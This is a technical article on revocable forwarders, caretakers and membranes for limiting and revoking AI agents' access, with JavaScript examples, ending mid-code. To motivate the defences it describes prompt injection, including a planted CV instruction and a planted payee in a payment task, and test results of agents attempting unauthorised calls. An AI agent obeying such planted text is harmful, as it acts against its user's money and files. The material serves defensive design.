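# Revocable forwarders, caretakers and membranes for time-limited AI agent grants

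## What a capability grants and why it cannot simply be taken back

Object-capability security controls what programs can do to one another and to files, accounts and devices. A program can use only the things it holds references to, and holding a reference is all the permission it needs. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed the original capability model in 1966, and later operating systems such as KeyKOS and programming languages such as E followed it. Once a program has a reference, nobody else can take it back, so programmers hand out wrappers instead. A caretaker passes calls on to the real object until its owner switches it off, and a membrane also wraps every object that a program reaches through it.

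The caretaker dates from the 1970s. These patterns have a new use with AI agents, because people now give agents access to their documents, code and email for a single task and need that access to end when the task does.

### Agents and prompt injection

An AI agent consists of a language model, which reads the conversation so far and proposes an action, and a runtime, the ordinary program that carries the action out. According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its arguments. The model emits a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments, such as a file name and some new text. The runtime performs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model stops requesting tools. (For a few tools,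 such as web search, Anthropic's servers do the runtime's job.) To say that an agent "holds" access to a file therefore means that its runtime holds the access and will use it at the model's request.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants text in material that a model will read, and the model follows that text as if it were an instruction from its user. A job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone will ever fix this completely. He points out that a model predicts the next token from all the text it is given and enforces no boundary between instructions and data. He advises putting firm limits outside the model on what the whole system can do. Coker (2026), in *Prompt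 Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that the security organisation OWASP still ranks prompt injection as the most dangerous threat to applications built on language models.

How much harm an injection can do depends on the access the agent already has. *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) observes that agents merge choosing an action with authorising it, two decisions that security systems normally keep separate. Because the agent's credentials often stay valid for a whole session, an attacker can redirect an agent that has already passed a check instead of having to break through the check.

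### Ambient authority and least authority

Most programs inherit the access of whoever starts them. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a thesis on building software from mutually untrusted parts, uses the card game Solitaire as an example. The game needs some memory and processor time, a window to draw in, the player's clicks, and one file for saving the score. But a conventional operating system lets it do everything its user can, so a corrupted copy could delete the user's files or search their email. The principle of least authority is to give each program only the access its job requires.

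In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro use the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. When a Unix program calls `open()` on a file name, it presents no credential for that file. The system allows or refuses the call based on the account the program runs under.

Ambient authority can also lead a non-malicious program to do damage. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from the software security company Semgrep, retells the standard case, which Norm Hardy came across at the computing firm Tymshare. A compiler there had write access to a system directory because it kept usage statistics in it. Users could choose where the compiler put their debugging output, and one of them named the billing file in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the write succeeded. Hardy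 called such a program a confused deputy. David C applies the term to language models, which he considers "inherently confusable".

Two ways of copying a file on Unix show how a program could manage with less. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, compare these commands:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The commands `cp foo.txt bar.txt` and `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` both copy the contents of `foo.txt` into `bar.txt`. With `cp`, the shell (the program that interprets what the user types) passes the two file names as strings, and `cp` has to open the files itself. Because the user might name any file, `cp` needs all of the user's authority over the file system. With `cat`, the shell opens both files first and passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are direct connections to the open files. On today's systems `cat` also runs with all the user's authority, but it could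 do this job with only the two descriptors.

Many agent tools work like `cp`. The model supplies a path as text, and the runtime looks it up with the runtime's full access. Semgrep points out that connecting more tools makes this worse. If an agent has access to email, a database and a command shell, all of them are available to the model at once, so an instruction hidden in an email can trigger a shell command.

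### Objects and references

The object-capability model does all its access control the way `cat` does. An object is a bundle of code and private state that responds to calls, and one object needs a reference to another to call it. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and permits its holder to use it. Unlike capabilities, data such as numbers and text can be guessed, but knowing a file's name gives no access to the file.

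Suppose that Alice has a shared folder and wants an agent to update one report in it. She is willing to give the agent 30 minutes. The folder and its files are objects with these methods:

```
folder.open(name)    returns the file with that name
file.read()          returns the file's text
file.write(text)     replaces the file's text
file.publish()       releases the file to readers; cannot be undone
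file.parent()        returns the folder that contains the file
```

Alice could call `folder.open("report")` herself and hand the resulting reference to the agent. That already improves on giving the agent her password, because the agent starts with one file instead of her whole account. Whether it stays with one file depends on how references spread. In Miller's account an object can come to hold a reference in four ways:

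- Initial conditions: it already held the reference when the system started.
- Parenthood: it created the other object, and at that moment it holds the only reference to it.
- Endowment: its creator held the reference and built it in. Alice's program could start the agent with the report already attached.
- Introduction: a third object that holds references to both of them sends it one in a message.

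Once a system is running, an object can get a reference only by creating the object it refers to or by receiving the reference from an object that already has it. Miller summarizes this rule as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references connects Alice's agent to the payroll database, no series of calls can create one, whatever an injected instruction tells the model to try. This guarantee holds only if the language or operating system blocks other ways to get references. C++ lets a program turn an integer into a pointer, and ordinary Java lets objects communicate through shared static variables, so neither language provides the guarantee without restrictions.

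An agent given one file in Alice's folder can reach the others through introduction, because a returned value can carry a reference just as an argument can. Calling `file.parent()` returns a reference to the folder, and the agent can then use `folder.open(name)` to open any other file in it.

### Permission and authority

Permission is the right to invoke an object directly. Authority covers all the effects a program can cause, directly or through other programs that act for it. Alice may give an agent permission to use one file, but the agent can affect the whole folder if a program with access to that folder acts for it.

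Someone can have authority without permission even when nobody passes on a reference. In Miller's example, Alice has permission to write to `/etc/passwd`, the Unix file that lists user accounts. Bob does not, but he has permission to talk to Alice, and she writes any text he asks her to into the file. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file. A security officer who checked the permissions would find only Alice's name, because Bob's authority depends partly on how Alice behaves.

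Prompt injection works the same way, with the agent in Alice's place. Someone with no permission on the report can add a paragraph to a document that the agent will read. If the agent follows instructions in the paragraph, that person has authority over the report for as long as the agent has access. David C recommends planning for the worst an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools.

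One way to estimate a program's authority is to trace every chain of references and assume that each program along it will pass on whatever it can. This estimate is safe, but it often rules out arrangements that are harmless. Miller prefers to take into account how programs will behave when there is good reason to rely on them. If Alice will write only Bob's new telephone number to the file, Bob has much less authority over it than the chain alone would allow. Wrappers depend on this second kind of reasoning. A caretaker holds a reference to the real object and could give it away, so Alice relies on its code not to do so.

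### Why the reference stays with the agent

When one program passes another a plain reference, the recipient gets what Miller calls "unconditional, full, and perpetual access". Nothing checks the recipient's calls to Alice's report when they arrive. The recipient can call `publish` and `parent` as well as `read` and `write`, though Alice wanted only an update. The reference doesn't enforce her thirty-minute limit, which is only her intention or perhaps an instruction she typed to the model, so it will still work the next day.

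Alice cannot delete the agent's capability either. According to Miller and colleagues, once a program holds a capability, nobody else can remove it, not even the creator of the object it refers to. This follows from the rules that make capabilities safe. The reference is in the holder's private state, and no program may access another's private state, whether to take a reference or to erase one. By the time Alice wants to revoke the capability, the agent may also have passed copies to other programs, and she has no list of them.

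An access control list, which most file sharing uses, stores the names of permitted users alongside the file. The owner can easily revoke access by deleting a name. However, the lists in common use identify accounts, so if the agent runs under Alice's account, the only name to delete is her own. Giving every agent session its own account would help, but Miller and colleagues note that such lists are hard to maintain when the parties on them constantly appear and disappear.

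An agent keeps any reference it receives, and some security researchers concluded from this that capability systems cannot support revocation. Miller and colleagues accept that the agent keeps the reference but call the conclusion a myth. Alice can choose which object the reference leads to, and if it leads to a caretaker, she can make the reference useless without removing it.

### What Alice's grant has to achieve

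A grant is one act of giving an agent access to an object, with its own limits and end. Alice's grant needs to be limited, to expire, to be revocable before it expires, and to be recorded.

Limiting the agent's access means giving it only the report and the methods an update requires, `read` and `write`. The agent must not be able to reach the folder through `parent`. Alice should decide whether to allow publishing, which is currently a side effect of opening the file. Restricting methods is sometimes too coarse. Suresh and Gao describe an agent that is allowed to make payments and reads a transaction record in which an attacker has planted a payee. The payment tool is right for the task and only the recipient is wrong, so the arguments must be checked too.

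The grant should expire after 30 minutes without anyone having to remember to revoke it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in a study of coding agents titled *Lingering Authority*, uses that term for temporary access that outlasts the reason for it. A coding agent may need a file for one step of a job and keep access to it for the rest of the run, so an instruction injected an hour later can still use that access.

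Suresh and Gao point out that expiry limits when an agent can act but does not distinguish a legitimate call from an attacker's call made within the same period. If Alice sees strange text appearing in the report, she has to be able to end the grant immediately, before it expires. Stopping the whole agent would also end any unrelated work, and other programs to which the agent had passed the reference could still use it. Speed matters most for `publish`, because revoking access after publication does not unpublish the report.

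The record should show which calls the agent made under the grant, including those the system refused. David C recommends logging tool use because attackers usually need several attempts to get an injection right, and a run of failed calls may be the earliest sign of an attack. Alice also needs the record after the grant ends, to find out what the agent changed and whether anything went out to readers.

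## Wrapping one object so that access can be filtered and cut off

In *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (1974), Redell set out to let programs pass on their capabilities freely while owners kept the ability to withdraw access later. He was designing for "computer utilities", large shared machines on which members of the public would rent programs and data to one another. Trust between these people could change, for example if an employee left a company or a renter fell behind on payments. Redell proposed building revocation into the operating system through a mechanism he named generalized sealing. Miller's slightly simplified version, which he calls Redell's caretaker, needs only ordinary objects.

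### A caretaker and its gate

The pattern has a target, a flag, a caretaker that checks the flag before passing a call on, and a gate that changes the flag. Miller's code is in the language E. A JavaScript version looks like this:

```js
function makeCaretaker(target) {
  let enabled = true;
  const caretaker = new Proxy({}, {
    get(_, method) {
      return (...args) => {
        if (!enabled) throw new Error("disabled");
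        return target[method](...args);
      };
    }
  });
  const gate = {
    enable()  { enabled = true; },
    disable() { enabled = false; }
  };
  return { caretaker, gate };
}
```

A `Proxy` is a JavaScript object that runs the programmer's code whenever one of its methods is looked up. The caretaker can therefore forward any method without listing them all, and the same few lines work for a file, a calendar or a bank account. The flag `enabled` is a local variable of `makeCaretaker` that only the caretaker and the gate can access.

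Alice's program opens the report, wraps it and starts the agent with the wrapper:

```js
const file = folder.open("report");
const { caretaker, gate } = makeCaretaker(file);
agent.start(caretaker);    // Alice's program keeps file and gate
```

Suppose the model outputs a request to add a sentence to the report, and the agent's runtime calls `caretaker.write("Sales rose 4%")`. The proxy returns a small function in place of `write`. That function checks `enabled`, which is true, then calls `file.write` with the same text and returns the result. The runtime sees no difference from using the file directly.

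Alice then notices strange text in the report and calls `gate.disable()`, which sets `enabled` to false. When the runtime next calls `caretaker.write("Sales fell 9%")`, using the same reference as before, the function throws an error instead of calling `file.write`. Alice's own reference to the file still works, and so does any other program's.

The check is inside the inner function, so it runs at every call. If it ran only when the agent looked up `write`, the agent could store the method in a variable and keep using it after Alice had called `disable`. Even with a check at every call, a slow operation could still take effect if Alice revokes access after the check has passed.

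A caretaker adds one extra call each time the object is used, and a chain of caretakers adds more. Miller and colleagues report that two capability operating systems, KeyKOS and EROS, reduce this overhead by caching the object at the end of a chain.

### Pausing a grant and ending it for good

The code above follows Miller's 2006 version, whose gate can switch access back on. In the 2003 version by Miller and Shapiro there is no flag, and the gate erases the caretaker's reference to the target:

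```js
const gate = { revoke() { target = null; } };
```

The caretaker then has nothing to forward calls to. The gate has no other copy of the reference, so nobody who holds the gate, including Alice or an attacker, can use it to restore access. To give the agent access again, Alice would have to make a new caretaker from her own reference to the file.

A reversible gate is useful for pausing access. When Alice sees the strange text, she may not know whether the agent is following an injected instruction or has just written a bad sentence. She can disable the caretaker, investigate, and enable it again if nothing is wrong. The agent can then carry on with the reference it already has.

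Once the task is over, erasing the caretaker's reference to the file is better than disabling the caretaker. A disabled caretaker still holds that reference, so a single mistaken call to `enable` would restore access through every copy of the caretaker, including copies in programs Alice has never heard of. One gate can easily have both `disable` and `enable` for use during the task and `revoke` for the end of it.

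### Who holds the gate

Only Alice's program should hold the gate. If the agent held the reversible version, it could call `enable` as soon as Alice had called `disable`, and injected text could cause it to do so. The agent cannot reach the gate through the caretaker, because the two objects share a variable but neither returns the other. A programmer can accidentally undo this separation, for instance by putting `enable` and `disable` on the caretaker for convenience or by adding the gate to the model's list of tools. An agent that held a gate with only `revoke` could not extend its own access, but an attacker could get it to revoke that access halfway through the update.

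Each grant also needs its own caretaker. Suppose Alice gives a drafting agent and a proofreading agent the same caretaker for a file. If the proofreader misbehaves, she can't cut off its access without cutting off the drafter's too, and a log kept at the caretaker won't show which agent made a call. If she makes a separate caretaker for each agent, she can disable one and leave the other working.

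Copies of a caretaker within one grant stop working together, as they should. The drafting agent can pass a helper program only the caretaker, because the agent never had the file. Miller and colleagues point out that switching off the forwarder cuts off everyone who received it, directly or indirectly. Alice should therefore not re-enable yesterday's caretaker for today's task, since yesterday's helpers may still have it.

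### The dispute over whether capability systems can revoke

Twenty-seven years after Redell's thesis, Chander, Mitchell and Dean (2001), in *A State-Transition Model of Trust Management and Access Control*, compared capabilities with access control lists and with trust management, which limits how far access rights can spread. They wrote that in systems where capabilities are unforgeable references, "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible".

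Miller and Shapiro reply that this analysis covers permissions but not authority. In Alice's case, the agent never had permission to use the file. It had permission to use the caretaker, and it still has that permission after she calls `disable`. The call ends the agent's authority to change the report, but someone who looks only at permissions would miss this and might conclude that Alice has revoked nothing. Miller and Shapiro add that, as far as they know, nobody who declared revocation impossible had found a flaw in Redell's design.

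Miller and colleagues explain how the claim that revocation is infeasible could have seemed obvious. The 2001 paper models capabilities as something like keys to locked doors. Only people hold keys, so a door can never hold the key to another door. A caretaker would have to be a door that holds a key, because Alice gives others access to it and it has its own access to something else. Miller and colleagues accept that revocation is infeasible in a model that rules out caretakers, but they object that the 2001 comparison leaves out most real capability systems, which let any object hold references to others.

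The reply is convincing, since a caretaker is a working counterexample. But caretakers do make auditing harder. As Miller and Shapiro point out, a list of everyone with permission to use the file would leave out the agent behind the caretaker, so Alice needs her own record of which agent received which caretaker. She also relies on the caretaker's code, which she can read because it is only about fifteen lines long.

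### Filtering by method

The caretaker still forwards every method, including `publish` and `parent`. Miller describes filtering forwarders, which let only certain messages through, as a variation on the same pattern. Alice can add a list of allowed methods as a second parameter, `makeCaretaker(target, allowed)`, and check it next to the flag:

```js
return (...args) => {
  if (!enabled) throw new Error("disabled");
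  if (!allowed.includes(method)) throw new Error("not allowed");
  return target[method](...args);
};
```

She then calls `makeCaretaker(file, ["read", "write"])`, and the agent can update the report but not publish it.

A list of forbidden methods would be weaker. If a later version of the file object gained a `share` method, a list that forbade only `publish` and `parent` would let it through. Nearly all JavaScript objects also inherit a built-in method named `valueOf`, which by default returns the object itself. With the first version of the caretaker, the agent could call `caretaker.valueOf()`, receive the unwrapped file and keep it after Alice revoked access. The list of allowed methods blocks that call.

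### Filtering by argument

Alice's agent can change only one report because the object she wrapped is that report. Many agent tools instead take a file name or path as text, which a forwarder has to check. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a design for coding agents in which each capability combines a type of effect (reading, writing or running a command) with a test on the arguments. For reading and writing, the test is whether the path lies inside a permitted directory. The forwarder must work out where the path leads before applying the test, because `reports/../payroll.txt` starts with the name of a permitted directory but leads out of it, and a symbolic link can do the same. Since the runtime holds the capabilities, injected text can cause the model to propose a call but cannot add to what is allowed.

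A forwarder can also rewrite an argument instead of refusing it. *Declarative Policies for Capability Control*, by Dimoulas, Moore and colleagues, gives the example of a web page with two plugins, a to-do list and a deadline manager, which both save data in the browser's local storage. Each plugin gets a wrapper that adds a fixed prefix to every key. When the to-do list saves something under `monday`, the wrapper saves it under `todo.monday`. The to-do list can't name the deadline manager's entries, so its wrapper never has to refuse a request for them.

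Some arguments are harder to interpret than a path or a key. In *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), each application supplies a function that takes a proposed call with its arguments and returns the permissions it needs. In the paper's calendar example, the user has granted an agent read-only access to June 2026, so the framework blocks a request for July and an attempt to add an event on 29 June. The same permissions apply to an agent that uses a web browser, where the framework covers the forbidden parts of the page before the agent can view them.

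Sharma and Grossman tested this in case studies by triggering the forbidden requests by hand, so their results show that the mechanism works but not how well it resists attack. They acknowledge its weak point, which is that the framework has to trust the application's function. If a call reads events up to mid-February but the function reports only January, the framework will let the call through. Overlapping grants can also mislead the user. If someone grants October 2026 and then all of 2026, removing either permission still leaves October covered by the other. The same problem arises when one agent holds two caretakers for the same file.

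Suresh and Gao's policy engine also requires the agent to declare an intent with each request, and refuses any intent that is not on the list for that capability. An agent under an attacker's influence can declare an approved intent, so this check is much weaker than one on a path or a recipient. But it does stop the agent from taking a token issued for one declared purpose and using it for another.

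### The right tool with the wrong recipient

Many agent systems stop at a list of allowed tools. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, show with a payment tool why this is too coarse. A user asks an agent to pay $100 to BillPay, and an attacker has planted text telling the agent to pay Mallory:

```
send_money("BillPay", 100)
send_money("Mallory", 100)
```

A list that allows `send_money` allows both calls.

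In ToolFence, a separate language model lists the tools a task requires, the number of uses and the permitted source of each sensitive argument before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. This model receives only the user's request and a vetted description of the tools. A sensitive argument usually has to match a value in the user's request exactly, but it may instead come from a particular field in a particular tool's output, such as the payee's name in a bill that the user told the agent to read.

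A program with no language model in it then checks each call against these requirements. Mallory doesn't become an authorised recipient just because the agent reads that name in the planted text. When the agent proposes a step that the requirements don't cover, another isolated model reviews it and may authorise it.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with four older models on four benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which measures how tool-using agents cope with injected instructions, attacks on Qwen3-max succeeded 21.2% of the time without a defence and never with ToolFence. When nobody was attacking, the agent completed 64.3% of tasks with ToolFence and 66.3% without it. For Llama 3.3 on a second benchmark, ASB, removing the argument check raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0% but hardly changed the share of tasks completed under attack.

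They also compared grants of increasing precision on 551 recorded proposals, of which 285 were unauthorised. Each row of the table keeps the checks above it and adds one:

| Check added | Unauthorised calls admitted, AgentDojo Banking | Unauthorised calls admitted, ASB |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | 89% | 89% |
| Source of the arguments | 85% | 80% |
| Stage of the task | 45% | 40% |
| Number of uses | 6% | 0% |

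None of these grants refused a legitimate call. The source of the arguments seems to matter little in the table, partly because Li and colleagues added calls made at the wrong stage and repeats of calls that had already used up their budget. The last two checks caught 113 proposals each, compared with 23 for the argument check. The figures show that each check catches something the others miss, but they are weak evidence of how common each kind of attack is.

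All five unauthorised calls that passed every check came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord. Checking where a value came from cannot help when the user has been deceived. ToolFence also did worse against AgentLAB, a benchmark of long attacks that spread their instructions over many records. These attacks still succeeded 29.4% of the time against Qwen3-max, down from 76.3% without a defence. Li and colleagues say one reason is that the reviewing model may approve a harmful step if enough records make it look necessary for the job.

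### What agent frameworks check by default

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three common toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, none of them checks the argument values in a model's proposed call against a policy before the call takes effect. All three control which tools the model can use, and "capability" in the title means only that a tool is on the list of those the model can use.

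LangChain looks up the tool the model named and runs it with the model's arguments. It may check their form, rejecting text in place of an amount, for example, but it accepts any well-formed account number. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. Stripe's toolkit restricts the kinds of action available, and the developer's access key restricts them further, but within those limits the toolkit forwards whatever amount and customer the model chose. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's own servers, which may check more. His finding concerns the defaults, and developers can add human approval or their own checks.

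To demonstrate the problem, he gave LangChain a tool for changing a merchant's payout account in a simulated payment system. He also supplied a fixed model output that named an attacker's account, and LangChain made the change. He then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a filter he had written, which refused it because the account was not on the merchant's list. ScopeGate refuses calls to tools that its policy does not mention, calls with a restricted argument whose value is not on a list, and payments above a ceiling. For some tools it also requires a key that prevents accidental repeats.

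ScopeGate refused all 48 of the attacks that Mellafe Zuvic wrote in advance. It also refused all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that was told why each call was refused and could try again. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. He designed these small tests himself and does not present them as proof that the filter can't be bypassed. There is clearer evidence that a filter like this is needed. In his tests of 27 models, cheaper models of the kind that companies run in large numbers attempted the unauthorised action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for flagship models.

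Mellafe Zuvic also insists that no part of the policy may come from a language model, even one that wrote it in advance, because an attacker who can influence the model could then influence the policy. ToolFence does not meet this condition, since one model writes its requirements and another can extend them. When Li and colleagues fixed the policy by switching off the reviewing model, the agent completed 35.8% of tasks under attack, down from 44.3% and below the 40.1% it completed with no defence. Letting a model extend the policy may be worth the risk for an open-ended job, but Alice knows beforehand that the agent needs one file and two methods, so she can write the policy herself and lose nothing.

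### Filtering by running total

ScopeGate applies its ceiling to each payment separately, so an agent with a ceiling of $100 could make ten payments of $90. To limit the total, a forwarder has to remember earlier calls:

```js
function makePayer(account, payee, limit) {    // amounts in cents
  let spent = 0;
  return {
    pay(recipient, amount) {
      if (recipient !== payee) throw new Error("wrong recipient");
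      if (!Number.isSafeInteger(amount) || amount <= 0)
        throw new Error("bad amount");
      if (spent + amount > limit) throw new Error("over the limit");
      spent += amount;
      return account.pay(recipient, amount);
    }
  };
}
```

Alice can put a caretaker around this object with `makeCaretaker(makePayer(account, "BillPay", 50000), ["pay"])`. The agent can then pay BillPay up to $500 in total, and she can cut off its access at any time.

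The line that rejects bad amounts is easy to get wrong. A negative amount would lower the total and make room for more spending. Computer arithmetic also has a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for which every greater-than or less-than comparison is false, so a filter that only checks whether the amount is above the limit will let it through. An early version of ScopeGate had this fault, which Mellafe Zuvic's own tests exposed. In a running total, one NaN would make the total NaN, and every later payment would pass. The code avoids this by defining a valid amount and rejecting everything else.

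`makePayer` adds the amount to the total before it makes the payment, so two simultaneous payments cannot both use the same remaining money. However, a failed payment still counts toward the total. To handle this problem in its limits on the number of uses, ToolFence reserves a use before the call and gives it back only after confirming that the action did not happen.

A running total also affects how Alice divides up her grants. If she calls `makePayer` twice, once for each of two agents, each agent gets its own $500 limit and she could lose $1,000. If she calls it once and wraps the result in a separate caretaker for each agent, the agents share one limit and she can still cut off each agent separately.

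Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* extends the same idea from money to everything a task has used. It proposes checking every action against the agent's identity, the task it is authorised to do and the sensitive resources that task has already used. This history can only reduce what the task may do next. For example, such a policy could stop an agent from sending email once it had read the payroll.

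### What a single caretaker assumes

These filters control the calls that go in. The caretaker passes back whatever the target returns, unchanged, so it is safe only if the target never hands out itself or its neighbours. Miller and Shapiro state the first half of this assumption in a footnote to their code, where Alice has to assume that the target won't give its users direct access to itself. The neighbours matter because they may lead back to the target. Without the list of allowed methods, Alice's agent could do this:

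```js
const f = caretaker.parent();           // before Alice revokes access
f.open("report").write("Sales fell");   // still works after gate.disable()
```

The folder and the report reached this way have no caretaker around them, so the flag has no effect.

Leaving `parent` off the list closes this route. Alice allows only `read`, which returns text that carries no access, and `write`, which returns nothing. She has to check what each allowed method returns, and check again when someone changes the file's code. Arguments can cause the same leak. If the file had a method that accepted a function from the agent and called it after each change, the file might pass itself to that function, giving the agent direct access to the file.

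Restricting access to the target also depends on the other code that holds it. Dimoulas and colleagues point out that in their web page, the programmer must trust not only the wrapper not to give away the storage object, but also any other component that has the object and deals with the plugins, which could be a large part of the page. They propose attaching to a capability a list of the components that may use it. The language checks this list at each use, so a component that is not on it cannot use a leaked reference.

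Some tasks need methods that return objects. If Alice wrapped the whole folder and allowed `open`, the agent would get each file it opened without a caretaker around it. Calling `gate.disable()` would then stop the agent from opening more files, but the agent could still change the ones it had already opened.

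## Extending the wrapper to every object reached through it

Suppose the figures for Alice's report are in other files in the same folder. The agent then has to call `open`, so Alice wraps the folder instead of the report and allows only that method:

```js
const { caretaker, gate } = makeCaretaker(folder, ["open"]);
agent.start(caretaker);

// The agent's runtime:
const report = caretaker.open("report");   // the file, with no wrapper
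const bare = report.parent();              // the folder, with no wrapper

// After Alice calls gate.disable():
caretaker.open("budget");                  // throws an error
bare.open("budget").write("Sales fell");   // still works
```

Alice never allowed `parent`, but her list covers only calls to the caretaker, so one permitted call has given the agent permanent access to the whole folder. *Proxies* (Van Cutsem and Miller, 2010), a proposal for adding proxies to JavaScript, describes the same leak in an object with a method that returns the object itself. The leak is a case of what programmers call the two-body problem, in which a program can get either the wrapper or the wrapped object without the other because they are separate objects.

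Alice could fix `open` by writing a version that puts a caretaker around each file before returning it. She would have to do the same for every other method that returns an object, and she would end up with a separate gate for each file. A membrane wraps every returned object automatically and uses one gate for all of them.

### Wrapping results and arguments

Miller sets out the algorithm in E, using an example from the programmer Marc Stiegler. He coined the term "membrane" but did not invent the idea. In a comment on *What is a membrane?*, a blog post by Edward Yang, he traces it to KeySAFE, a 1989 security design for the KeyKOS operating system. A JavaScript version looks like this:

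```js
function makeMembrane(target) {
  let enabled = true;
  function wrap(value) {
    if (Object(value) !== value) return value;    // plain data
    return new Proxy({}, {
      get(_, method) {
        return (...args) => {
          if (!enabled) throw new Error("disabled");
          return wrap(value[method](...args.map(wrap)));
        };
      }
    });
  }
  const gate = {
    enable()  { enabled = true; },
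    disable() { enabled = false; }
  };
  return { wrapper: wrap(target), gate };
}
```

The function `wrap` returns text, numbers and other plain data unchanged, and puts a caretaker around anything else. Unlike in Alice's earlier caretaker, the line that forwards the call now wraps every argument before passing it to the real object, and wraps the result before returning it to the caller. All the caretakers read the same variable, `enabled`, so a single assignment switches them all off.

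Wrapping the arguments stops a file from passing a direct reference to itself to an object that the agent supplies. Alice therefore no longer has to trust the target. Miller writes that with a membrane she can keep the two sides apart "even if they both strive to remain connected".

A thrown error can also leak an unwrapped reference, because it is an object and can carry one. Van Cutsem and Miller's version wraps whatever the target throws. The code here omits this for brevity, but Alice's program would need it.

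### Following the agent's calls

Suppose that files also have a method `watch(listener)`, which calls `listener.changed(file)` after every change to the file. Alice now gives the agent a membrane around the folder:

```js
const { wrapper, gate } = makeMembrane(folder);
agent.start(wrapper);

// The agent's runtime:
const report = wrapper.open("report");
const parent = report.parent();
const text = report.read();
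report.watch(listener);
```

The membrane passes text through unchanged, including the name "report" in the call to `open` and the text that `read` returns. When `open` returns the file, the membrane wraps it before the agent receives it. When the agent calls `parent` on the file, the membrane wraps the folder that comes back. The agent can do nothing with the wrapped folder that it could not already do with `wrapper`. `valueOf`, which extracted the bare file from the first version of the caretaker, now returns a wrapper.

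The listener belongs to the agent, so passing it to `watch` sends it through the membrane in the other direction, and the file receives a wrapper around it. When someone changes the report, the file calls `changed` on that wrapper with itself as the argument. The membrane wraps the file before calling the agent's listener, so the agent receives only a wrapper.

After Alice calls `gate.disable()`, the references stand as follows:

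| Reference | Holder | After revocation |
|---|---|---|
| `wrapper`, the folder | Agent | Every call throws an error |
| `report`, from `open` | Agent | Every call throws an error |
| `parent`, from `parent()` | Agent | Every call throws an error |
| The file passed to `listener.changed` | Agent | Every call throws an error |
| The wrapper around `listener` | File | Every call throws an error |
| `text`, from `read()` | Agent | Unchanged |
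| `folder` and the files themselves | Alice's program | Work as before |

If Alice edits the report the next day, the file will still call the listener through its wrapper, and the call will throw an error inside her own `write`. The file's code should catch errors from listeners and drop any listener that fails.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

A membrane makes the agent's access to everything it reaches temporary, but it doesn't reduce what the agent can reach. Until Alice revokes access, the agent can open every file in the folder and publish it. She can add a list of allowed methods, as she did with the caretaker, which then applies to every object that comes through. Stefan and Mitchell, in *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ*, use a read-only wrapper to show why the restriction needs to cover returned objects. If an object's `read` method returns a reference to the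 object itself, a single read-only wrapper lets the caller write through that reference. A read-only membrane wraps the returned reference, making it read-only too.

The code above can't do this yet because it treats all objects alike. A list containing only `open` and `read` would also stop the file from calling `changed` on the agent's listener, so the membrane has to check the list only on calls from the agent's side.

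The same list of method names also applies to every object behind the membrane, so Alice can't use one list to let the agent read all the files but write only to the report. She can instead give the agent a read-only membrane around the folder and a separate caretaker for the report that allows `read` and `write`, then switch off both gates at the end.

### Keeping track of which object is which

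Miller notes that his short version has the security properties he wants but is not yet efficient enough for practical use. It also confuses programs that compare objects. Each time the report crosses the membrane it gets a new wrapper, so this comparison is false even though both calls return the same file:

```js
wrapper.open("report") === wrapper.open("report")
```

An agent's runtime that kept a list of the files it had already updated would fail to find the report in that list. In a 2012 discussion on the JavaScript designers' mailing list, Miller points out that much JavaScript code depends on comparing objects by identity, including the standard way to search a list (Bruant, Van Cutsem and colleagues, 2012, *Membranes, unmediated access to objects through Object.getPrototypeOf*).

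References that return to their own side of the membrane cause a second problem. Suppose the folder has a method `archive(file)`, which looks for the file in the folder's list and moves it. The agent calls `wrapper.archive(report)`, where `report` is already a wrapper around one of the folder's files. Since `report` is an object, the membrane wraps it again, and the folder receives a wrapper around a wrapper and finds no match in its list. Every further round trip adds two more layers.

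A working membrane therefore records what it has wrapped. Van Cutsem and Miller describe two tables, one mapping each object to its wrapper and the other mapping each wrapper to its object. An object that crosses the membrane twice gets the same wrapper both times, and when a wrapper crosses back, the membrane replaces it with the original object.

Removing a wrapper also removes its checks. Yang explains that this is acceptable only because the unwrapped object goes to code on its own side, which may use it freely. A membrane must therefore know which side a wrapper came from. Suppose Alice's program mistakenly stores the agent's wrapper for the report inside the folder. If the membrane removed wrappers in both directions, the agent's next call to `open` could fetch that wrapper, and the membrane would remove it and give the agent the bare file. *The concepts driving a membrane*, the documentation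 for the JavaScript library es-membrane, makes the same point about tables. References between two objects don't show which group each belongs to, so the library also records the group.

The version below keeps a pair of tables for each side:

```js
function makeMembrane(target) {
  let enabled = true;
  const makeSide = () =>
    ({ wrappers: new WeakMap(), originals: new WeakMap() });
  const inside = makeSide();      // Alice's folder and files
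  const outside = makeSide();     // the agent's objects

  function pass(value, from, to) {
    if (Object(value) !== value) return value;        // plain data
    if (from.originals.has(value))
      return from.originals.get(value);               // going home
    if (from.wrappers.has(value))
      return from.wrappers.get(value);                // crossed before
    const wrapper = new Proxy({}, {
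      get(_, method) {
        return (...args) => {
          if (!enabled) throw new Error("disabled");
          const passed = args.map(arg => pass(arg, to, from));
          return pass(value[method](...passed), from, to);
        };
      }
    });
    from.wrappers.set(value, wrapper);
    to.originals.set(wrapper, value);
    return wrapper;
  }

  const gate = {
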